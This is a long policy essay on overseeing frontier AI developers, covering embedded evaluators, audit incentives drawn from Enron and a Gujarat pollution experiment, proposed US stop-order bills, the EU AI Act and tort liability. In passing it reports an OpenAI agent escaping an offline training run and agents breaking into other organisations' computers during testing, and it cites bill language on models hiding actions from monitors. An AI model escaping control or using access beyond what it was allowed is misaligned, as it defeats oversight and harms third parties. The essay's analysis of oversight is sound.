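On September 12, 2026, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators are to have about the same access as employees. They should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine during training whether a model is acquiring the goals its developers intend (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Sam Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (Prothom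 Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

An embedded evaluator can notice problems while there is still time to act on them. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly offline training run that same month, an evaluator with an employee's access could have followed the response as it happened, while a yearly auditor would have read about it months later.

But the company can end the arrangement at any time, and no statute governs who must see the findings. Evaluators who work alongside the staff every day may also come to share their views, a problem Ayres and Braithwaite noticed between officials and managers.

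| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The developer, every year | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer agrees to | About the same as an employee's, by promise |
| Standard | The Act and the developer's own framework | Recognized industry standards, where they exist | The company's safety practices |
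| Who reads the result | The public and the state, with redactions | The audited company | No rule in law |
| What follows a failure | The attorney general may sue the developer | The state may strike off a bad auditor | No penalty in law |

### The auditor's own power

Like a disclosure duty, an audit doesn't make premise 3 true by itself, because the company still decides whether to release a model. An audit mainly transfers information, most of it to another private firm.

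This firm gains some power, and the four questions apply to it too. In Illinois, the auditor decides whether a company has "substantially" complied and which deviations are "material". It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these come from accounting, and specialists have hardly begun to write equivalents for frontier AI. The company can contest a finding by arguing with the auditor or hiring another, but a hospital that might be the target of an AI-assisted attack has no right to see the evidence or demand a second opinion. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor, although general contract and fraud law still applies.

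A harsh auditor can do a company considerable damage. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A lenient auditor is probably more dangerous to the public, because a clean report may persuade officials and customers to stop asking questions, which could be worse than having no audit.

Companies also influenced the rules for their auditors. Late amendments to SB 315 clarified who may conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and an organization called Secure AI. It was reasonable to clarify these points, and a leak during an audit could be dangerous, but Anthropic helped decide who may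 conduct audits that it will have to undergo.

### How payment distorted the audit of Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting.

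In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew Enron's accounting was aggressive, but they thought the fees from Enron might grow to $100 million a year, and they kept it. The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass, a specialist at the firm who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

Enron could influence its auditor, Arthur Andersen, without a bribe because Andersen hoped to get more work from it in later years. The fees Enron paid didn't formally depend on a favourable opinion, so they would have satisfied the rule in SB 315 against paying for results.

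An auditor can make more money by hiding a client's safety problems than by reporting them. Suppose an honest but damaging report loses the client with probability *d*, and the client is worth *V* in future profits. Suppose also that a false clean report is exposed with probability *c*, and that exposure costs the auditor *L*. Honesty is then more profitable only if *cL* is greater than *dV*. If the client is worth $10 million and a damaging report would lose it half the time, honesty costs $5 million on average. If exposure would cost $40 million but has only a 5 per cent chance, the false report costs $2 million on average. These figures are invented, and many auditors would be honest anyway, but dishonest auditors would keep more clients.

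Raising *L* alone may not help much. Exposure destroyed Andersen, which gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Enron brought in less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the risk made no sense for the firm as a whole, but the account mattered far more to the partners who handled it.

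Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from doing most consulting for the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. SB 315 doesn't create such a board or expressly ban consulting, although a court might treat a large consulting contract as a forbidden financial interest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential for pollution must have a yearly environmental audit. As in Illinois, the plants traditionally chose and paid the auditors themselves. The auditors measured air and water pollution, and the results went to the state's pollution regulator.

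Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group the old system continued. In the other, for two years, they made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a friendly one.
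- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they didn't depend on the plant for their money.
- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the readings. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of their readings lay just below the legal limit. In the reformed group, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked in both groups and were more honest under the new rules, so the difference was not simply due to better firms.

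Average pollution at plants in the reformed group then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (a fifth of the typical variation among plants), with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. This result is more important than the honest reporting, which is of little use unless plants change what they do.

In terms of the calculation above, random assignment and central payment brought *d* close to zero, and the back-checks raised *c*. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

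### What carries over to AI

Paying auditors from a central fund should be as easy for AI as for factories, and perhaps easier. Illinois already collects a fee from each large developer to cover the cost of administering its law, and it could collect the auditor's fee the same way. California's agency could assign each developer an auditor from the organizations it approves. Instead, both states have each company choose and pay its own auditor, as would the bill Anthropic drafted for Congress.

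Random assignment would work less well because there are so few auditors. If only three organizations can audit a frontier developer, each company will be assigned the same one about every three years, and each auditor will depend on a handful of companies for most of its work. A company could still hint at a consulting contract or a job, but it would lose the main threat Enron had over Andersen, which was to dismiss the auditor for a damaging report.

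How well back-checks work depends on what the auditor is checking. A second team could repeat a test of a model's hacking skills or recheck the dates in the earlier example, but it would be much harder to repeat a judgment about whether the head of safety has enough authority. Gujarat also had numerical limits for each pollutant, while AI companies write much of the standard they are audited against, so even an honest auditor may have little to report.

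The effect on pollution is the hardest result to extrapolate to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, so plant managers had reason to fear an honest reading. An AI company in Illinois would face a fine of a few million dollars and some bad publicity. The experiment gives good reason to expect auditors of AI companies to be honest if states change who appoints and pays them, but much weaker reason to expect safer models.

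### Proposals for a standard

Researchers have begun to propose standards for auditors. *Third-party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. It sets out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who should do the review, what information the reviewers should get and how much they should publish. Illinois adopted a similar kind of review.

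*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose lead writer is the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, goes further by proposing that auditors verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The public could better judge how much to trust a clean report if they knew its level of assurance, not just that the audit was independent.

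Under Amodei's June 2026 proposal, third parties would test the models themselves for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compares this to the technical inspections required for aircraft. Aircraft inspectors can rely on decades of crash investigations, but nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

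California's legislature chose not to write a standard yet. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new state commission develop one, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law tells the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rivals may object if one company proposes a test that suits only itself, but they have no reason to object to a test that is too easy for all of them.

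Someone also has to supervise the auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the recent state laws assume the existence of a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, but there isn't one, and they want Congress to create it. A federal law could still leave the Illinois audits in place. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposed broad preemption in his November 2026 essay, although Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden state audit laws. SB 315 lets developers comply with a federal law instead if that law includes equivalent audits.

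### Whether a certificate should protect a company in court

SB 813 began as a much bolder bill. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The victim could have rebutted this presumption with evidence.

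Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, was the official source of the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defended a similar bargain, in which companies would volunteer for certification by government-supervised private bodies and receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

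The case for such a shield is that companies need a reason to volunteer for audits. Without any legal benefit, a careful company pays for an audit that a careless one skips, and may create evidence against itself. The shield would also reward a developer for taking precautions that experts recommend, instead of leaving it to guess what a jury will think years later.

The case against presuming that a certified model's developer was careful is that victims would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes. Suppose a certifier approves a model after overlooking an obvious weakness, and the model then helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to overcome the presumption, and the developer would have most of the evidence. In an ordinary negligence case the hospital would already have to prove that the developer was careless, so the legal change is smaller than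 it sounds. But the developer's lawyers could tell the jury that the law presumes their client was careful, and the hospital might settle for less.

A liability shield would also worsen the auditor's incentives. A certificate that helps defeat a billion-dollar lawsuit is worth far more to a developer than one that only satisfies a filing requirement, so developers would have more reason to look for a lenient certifier, and certifiers would have more to gain by being lenient. This problem is much smaller if the state assigns and pays the certifier, as in Gujarat, but the early version of SB 813 would have let private certifiers charge for their work without being assigned this way.

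Under the final law, in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the jury a clean report, and the plaintiff can argue that the auditor was too friendly or examined too little. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable either. Illinois offers no special protection, and SB 315 leaves duties under other laws intact.

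A company that expects its audit report to be used in court will want the auditor to write as little as possible. Cooley advises developers to consider, before their first audit, the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. If companies route the most revealing parts of an audit through their lawyers, the published report may contain little that a jury or the attorney general could use.

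## Legal power to stop a model, and who controls the regulator

An American developer can obey every disclosure and audit law and still release a dangerous model. If an official can forbid the release or have the model withdrawn, part of the decision moves to a public institution, and premise 3 is true. The argument then depends on whether this official is more accountable than the company (premise 4) and whether the official's power is smaller or better checked (premise 5).

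### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has had such a power since August 2, 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can start by requesting documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline. The Commission can then evaluate the model, with help from independent experts if it wishes.

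Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the fine could reach 3 per cent of turnover, or €300 million.

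The Commission has fairly broad grounds for acting against a model. It can ask for safeguards only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, but the article doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawing a model. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", so a Commission that disliked what a chatbot told voters could at least argue that it had grounds to act.

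Developers have some protection. The AI Office may discuss the problem with them before the Commission makes a request. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* includes a recital giving developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, which requires officials to state the exact grounds for a measure and usually to give developers at least ten working days to reply. Developers can also go to the EU's courts. Voters have less direct control. The European Parliament elects the Commission's president and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but it's hard to imagine it doing so over one model.

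The Commission's power also ends at the EU's borders. It could keep a model off the European market, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from training the model in Texas or selling it in Brazil.

### The American bills

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, a month after he and Lori Trahan published their discussion draft. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must reach the same threshold as in California's SB 53 and come from a single incident in which the model helps somebody make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise the Secretary,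 who could overrule the Under Secretary.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to shut down a model after a "covered incident". Large developers would have to be technically able to do so. Covered incidents include cases where a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and cases where a model hides an action from a monitoring system or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

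The Secretary therefore couldn't block a model for what it might do in future. But a minor incident could be enough to justify an order, since an AI agent that deletes the wrong files has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government less power over releases but more access to models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. This access would include the model's weights (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill wouldn't require the government to approve the release, or the company to fix anything the NSA found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. It would also create an Artificial Intelligence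 Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Bill | Who decides | What must happen first | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing in the department, then a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A covered incident | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court within 60 days |
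| Secure AI Act | The company | The NSA has had access for 21 days | None needed, as nobody can block the release |

Other proposals also include testing before release. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to be tested by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January 2027, has published six principles, including enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. These principles are less specific than a bill, and their effect will depend heavily on who enforces the standards and how a developer can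 appeal.

None of these proposals had become law when the National Law Review assessed their prospects after the November 2026 midterms. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* also listed that bill as in committee. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. According to the National Law Review, the need for 60 votes in the Senate favours bipartisan bills like these two, but hearings will probably come before legislation. The president could also veto any bill that passes.

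### The regulator as a new center of power

An official who can block a general-purpose AI model has power over everyone who would have used it to write, do research or run a business, whereas one who can block a drug controls a single treatment for a few diseases. She may not need to block anything, because companies that depend on her approval have reason to please her. In republican political theory, she could dominate those companies without interfering with them.

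In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball explains how such a power might grow. He wrote the essay when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division. He assumes that over the next 10 to 20 years, AI will probably threaten the interests of well-organised groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups will put political pressure on regulators.

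Ball then imagines an official whose job at the new agency is to prevent catastrophes. If no catastrophe seems likely, she has little to do and wants to prove her worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lay off staff, and the teachers' union complains to legislators. The agency has no authority over education, but it regulates the models parents use, and legislators control its budget. So the official rereads a developer's safety paperwork, decides that it doesn't quite offer reasonable assurance, and demands the company's internal records or sues. The legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

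In the story, the AI industry's competitors use the agency. The industry itself hasn't captured it, and nobody takes a bribe. Ball believes a regulator of models "almost guarantees" that many beneficial uses will suffer in the long run.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a broader argument against licensing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse, so a regulator that insists on safety must limit the public to a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, instead of the full model. He expects that the few companies with the full model would become much more powerful than everyone else. Newcomers would need permission to compete with them, and the licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". People who want power would try to get jobs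 on the board or in the companies.

Enforcement would add to this power. Howard argues that people can easily copy models and could pool ordinary gaming computers to train them, so controlling them effectively would require surveillance of private machines. He would rather regulate risky applications, protect sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories, and let many people study open models.

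In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects to the conclusion that a few institutions should therefore control access. He thinks research becomes safer when many competent people can find mistakes. He mainly criticizes AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a policy that could silently make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make", an assumption that a state licensing board could also make.

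Later events have weakened some of Howard's argument. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which thousands of companies could have afforded. Konwinski puts it in the billions. American law has never required a licence to train a model, yet the most capable models are concentrated in a few firms, so doing without a regulator doesn't guarantee openness. Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do no harm until people use them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers during internal research and testing. One could call that a use, but a law limited to released products would not have covered it.

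Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would share enough computing power to work near the frontier. This could give people outside the leading companies more knowledge to challenge both those companies and a regulator. It wouldn't prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model, so it would complement a stop order more than replace one.

### What a narrow statute prevents

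A legislature can limit an agency through the wording of its powers, and Ball's story shows where the wording matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary couldn't stop an AI tutor to please a teachers' union, because losing teaching jobs isn't one of the listed harms. The Under Secretary also couldn't extend the law to smaller developers, because she could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Ball had complained that the Frontier Model Division could have changed a key threshold for modified models at will.

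The AI Kill Switch Act is much more open to Ball's objection. Every year, the Secretary would redefine which companies and technologies the Act covers, considering any factor she "determines relevant". This discretion, combined with the vague concept of an unintended goal, could turn an emergency power into a general one.

Even the FRONTIER Act is vague in places. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year, and license the private bodies that judge whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Under this test, an opponent of AI tutors, for example, could argue that their benefits are small. The Under Secretary would at least have to publish draft regulations, invite comments and explain the final choice, although businesses have often had the most influence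 during this process.

No statute can stop a later legislature from widening an agency's mandate. But Congress would have to do so openly, with a vote in both houses, whereas a company can rewrite its safety policy in a board meeting. A reader's comment beneath Ball's essay adds that having an agency may prevent a worse law, because if a scandal breaks out and no agency exists, politicians will legislate in a panic and may write something broader. Both this argument and Ball's are speculative.

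### Following one order

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were law and a developer planned to release a new model in March. One of the licensed bodies finds that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Under the bill, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but he can issue a provisional order at once if he thinks there is no time for that. The table assumes that he does so on March 1 and that everybody takes as long as the bill allows.

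| Date | What happens | Who can stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect | The Secretary, or a court if the law itself is unconstitutional |
| March 4 | Congress receives a copy | Congress, but only by passing a law |
| March 11 | The developer asks for a hearing | The Secretary |
| April 10 | The Secretary decides after the hearing | The Secretary |
| April 15 | The provisional order expires unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one | The Secretary |
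| After April 15 | The developer challenges the final order in court | A federal district judge, then an appeals court |
| July 14 | The final order expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding | The Secretary, by not renewing it |

The procedure includes several safeguards. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. He must publish the final order with written reasons, though he can redact secrets. Each order must also state the conditions for ending it. A developer that fixes its model can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and he must answer within 14 days.

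But for the first six weeks, hardly anyone outside the department can stop the order. The Secretary reviews his own decision, possibly through a hearing officer he has chosen. A court can't review a provisional order until he has issued a final one, unless the developer argues that the law or his authority under it is unconstitutional. If he lets the provisional order expire, a court might never decide whether it was justified. A hostile Secretary could therefore disrupt a product launch on weak evidence and then let the order expire. He couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts, and Congress would receive a copy of the first, but the bill requires him to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

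The procedure also protects the developer much better than the public. If the Secretary ignores the warning about the virus, the bill gives the people at risk no way to object. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The Secretary must tell Congress about every order he issues, but the bill doesn't require him to list the warnings he decided not to act on. Adding such a list would be easy and would let legislators see whether he was failing to use his power. A legislature could go further and let a public-interest group of the kind Ayres and Braithwaite proposed demand that he make a decision and give his reasons.

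The hospital that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its own software is in a similar position. It can't ask for the department's hearing. After a final order, it might persuade a court that the order harms it enough to let it sue, but the bill doesn't clearly give it that right.

### How much judges would check

When the case reaches the district court, the judge can overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. She asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and explained his decision sensibly, not whether she would have made the same decision. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast that a new model could help somebody make a virus is that kind of prediction.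 The evidence may also be secret, and judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

Judges defer less to agencies on the meaning of a statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A judge would therefore decide for herself how close a danger must be to count as "impending", but she would probably accept the Secretary's estimate of how dangerous the model was. Narrow wording is more useful than a general right to appeal because it gives the judge a question she is willing to answer.

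Courts can also recognise a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Secretary of Commerce from adding a citizenship question to the census because his stated reason seemed contrived. But the ruling came 15 months after he announced the question. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts must act quickly and the district judge must set a timetable within ten days, but the bill sets no deadline for her decision. In the meantime the order stays in force unless she suspends it.

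AI companies work on a shorter schedule. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. If an order delays a model by six weeks, a competitor may already have a better one by the time the developer can sue, and winning the case won't bring back the customers the developer lost. A developer that knows this may accept conditions the Secretary had no right to impose, without a judge ever reviewing them.

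Slow procedures can also favour the company. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that under this proposal CAISI couldn't block a release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. The requirement would therefore restrain companies only to the extent that CAISI could finish evaluations in time. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers CAISI's $15 million budget too little for reliable testing. A legislature could cut that budget to weaken the tests without abolishing them.

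Whichever side gets its way until the procedure ends has an advantage. That is the company under OpenAI's proposal and the Secretary under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft bill would avoid the Secretary's advantage by requiring a judge's order first, but could lose time in a real emergency. A compromise would let the Secretary act immediately and require a judge's approval within two weeks. Federal courts already apply a 14-day limit, with limited exceptions, to restraining orders they issue without notifying the other side. The judge might still defer to the Secretary, but the Secretary would have to present some evidence to an outsider before the delay to the model had done most of its damage.

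### When elected officials abuse the power

The main reason to think premise 4 is true is that elections are supposed to make the regulator answerable to voters. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at any time, and voters can replace the president. But the power to dismiss the Secretary also lets a president order the Secretary to punish a company that criticised him, or to spare one whose owners funded his campaign. Voters choose a president every four years on many issues, so they are unlikely to vote him out over the treatment of one model.

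Protecting the official from dismissal would reduce this danger. In the earlier example, she served a fixed term and the government could remove her only for misconduct. But voters would then have less control over her, and the Supreme Court might not allow it. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reasoning that the president must be able to control officials who exercise his powers.

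The FRONTIER Act instead tries to bind the president directly. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official imposed such a restriction any other way, the developer could ask a court to declare it unenforceable. This would improve on the present situation, in which the administration could suspend Anthropic's models in June by an export order. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, described letters from senators who still wanted to know what standards the government used.

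However, the limit applies only when officials act wholly or largely on that ground. A president who said he was worried about espionage, or about exports to China, could argue that the Act didn't apply. The bill also excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the Secretary couldn't use this power to stop a lawful government programme from taking a risk with a model, even if he could stop a company from taking the same risk.

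In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for blocking a model. Critics of the present arrangements want something similar. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their most sensitive tests secret but publish the level of computing power or capability at which they review a model. Export controls on computer chips already work this way. Developers would then know in advance whether they were subject to review, which would make it harder for officials to single out a company they dislike.

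### Copies that nobody can recall

A stop order works best on a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep using their copies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anybody who knowingly helps them break it, and would cover modified versions of the model. But a criminal abroad who has already downloaded the weights can ignore the order. This is a good reason to test open-weight models before release, and it is why Howard expects regulators to want control over private computers.

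In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a national register of frontier models as another way to enforce an order. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested each model, but wouldn't have to meet any standard. Businesses could buy access only to registered models and would face penalties if they didn't check that a model was registered. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend a model's registration, and businesses would have to stop using it. In one possible design, a business's software would check the register every time it used the model.

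This would make buyers do much of the enforcement and avoid inspecting people's homes. Registration alone would give the government little more than information, but the power to suspend would let one office stop thousands of businesses from using a model within minutes. That power needs the same limits as any other stop order, and perhaps stricter ones because it would affect so many businesses at once.

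### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball later proposed a different kind of regulation with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the law should apply to the few large companies at the frontier, whatever models they build. Their example rule would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They take no position on whether the rules should require simple disclosure, the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, or something in between.

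They think computing power is a poor way to decide which models to regulate. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many larger ones. It almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is also difficult to count, because a law would have to specify whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and officials would have to investigate whether they had.

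Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal its methods, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. A drug that is safe when it leaves the factory usually stays safe, but a bank's failures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. American law therefore regulates drugs largely one by one and banks as companies. If AI companies were regulated like banks, it would matter less whether a changed model counts as "new", because a company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

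One objection to the spending limit is that a company might divide itself into several smaller ones to stay below it, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less.

Regulating only large companies would ease some of the worries about concentrated power, because start-ups, universities and small open-source projects could work without asking permission. Legislators would also find it easier to see whom the agency regulates, since they understand company budgets better than counts of computing operations.

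But the agency would have more power over each company it did regulate. Besides blocking dangerous models, it could put pressure on a developer through its supervision of hiring, security and management, and it could use most of these powers without a public order that a court could review. Ball's teachers' union would have just as much reason to lobby such an agency, because the same companies would make the AI tutors. An order that stopped the whole company would also be far more drastic than one that stopped a model, because it would affect customers who rely on older and safer products.

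A law can combine the two approaches by supervising companies based on their size and stopping particular models based on their danger. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, while an emergency order must name the models it covers. The order can also apply to a smaller developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold.

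It couldn't reach a dangerous model below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such models become common. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to what Howard recommended in 2023.

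## Liability: how the prospect of damages changes a company's decisions

A regulator must decide that a model is dangerous before stopping it. Tort liability only makes the company pay for harm afterwards, so no official can withhold approval to punish a critic or please a teachers' union. This appeals to people who distrust regulators. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that in October 2026 the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubted American law covers rogue agents.

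### What a victim has to prove

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because her doctors can't see her records, and the hospital loses millions of dollars in income. The police never catch the criminals, so the patient's family and the hospital sue the developer.

The family could start with negligence, the general tort of carelessness. Keith (2026) explains in *Panel* that a plaintiff generally has to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The family would need to name a precaution the developer should have taken, such as suspending accounts whose activity looks like hacking. They would also have to show that the developer could have foreseen the crime, which it could hardly deny if it had rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity.

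The hospital might recover nothing for its lost income even if the family won, because negligence law protects people from economic loss only in narrow circumstances, as Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Courts also tend to ask narrow questions about carelessness, as the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability*. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil similarly expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a capable model.

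Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defect in its product causes. The family would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product, not a service. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled that question for software. They would then have to prove a defect, usually by describing a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. The developer might reply that a model able to find weaknesses for a hospital's security staff can also find them for criminals, and that this doesn't make it defective.

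Product liability also depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover damage done by a model that criminals stole, or by a company's agents during internal testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Under strict liability, the developer owes damages no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The family would have to show that the model caused the death and that attacks of this kind are among the dangers that justify the rule. Courts would have to extend the doctrine considerably to cover AI development, and even then they might hold only the criminals responsible.

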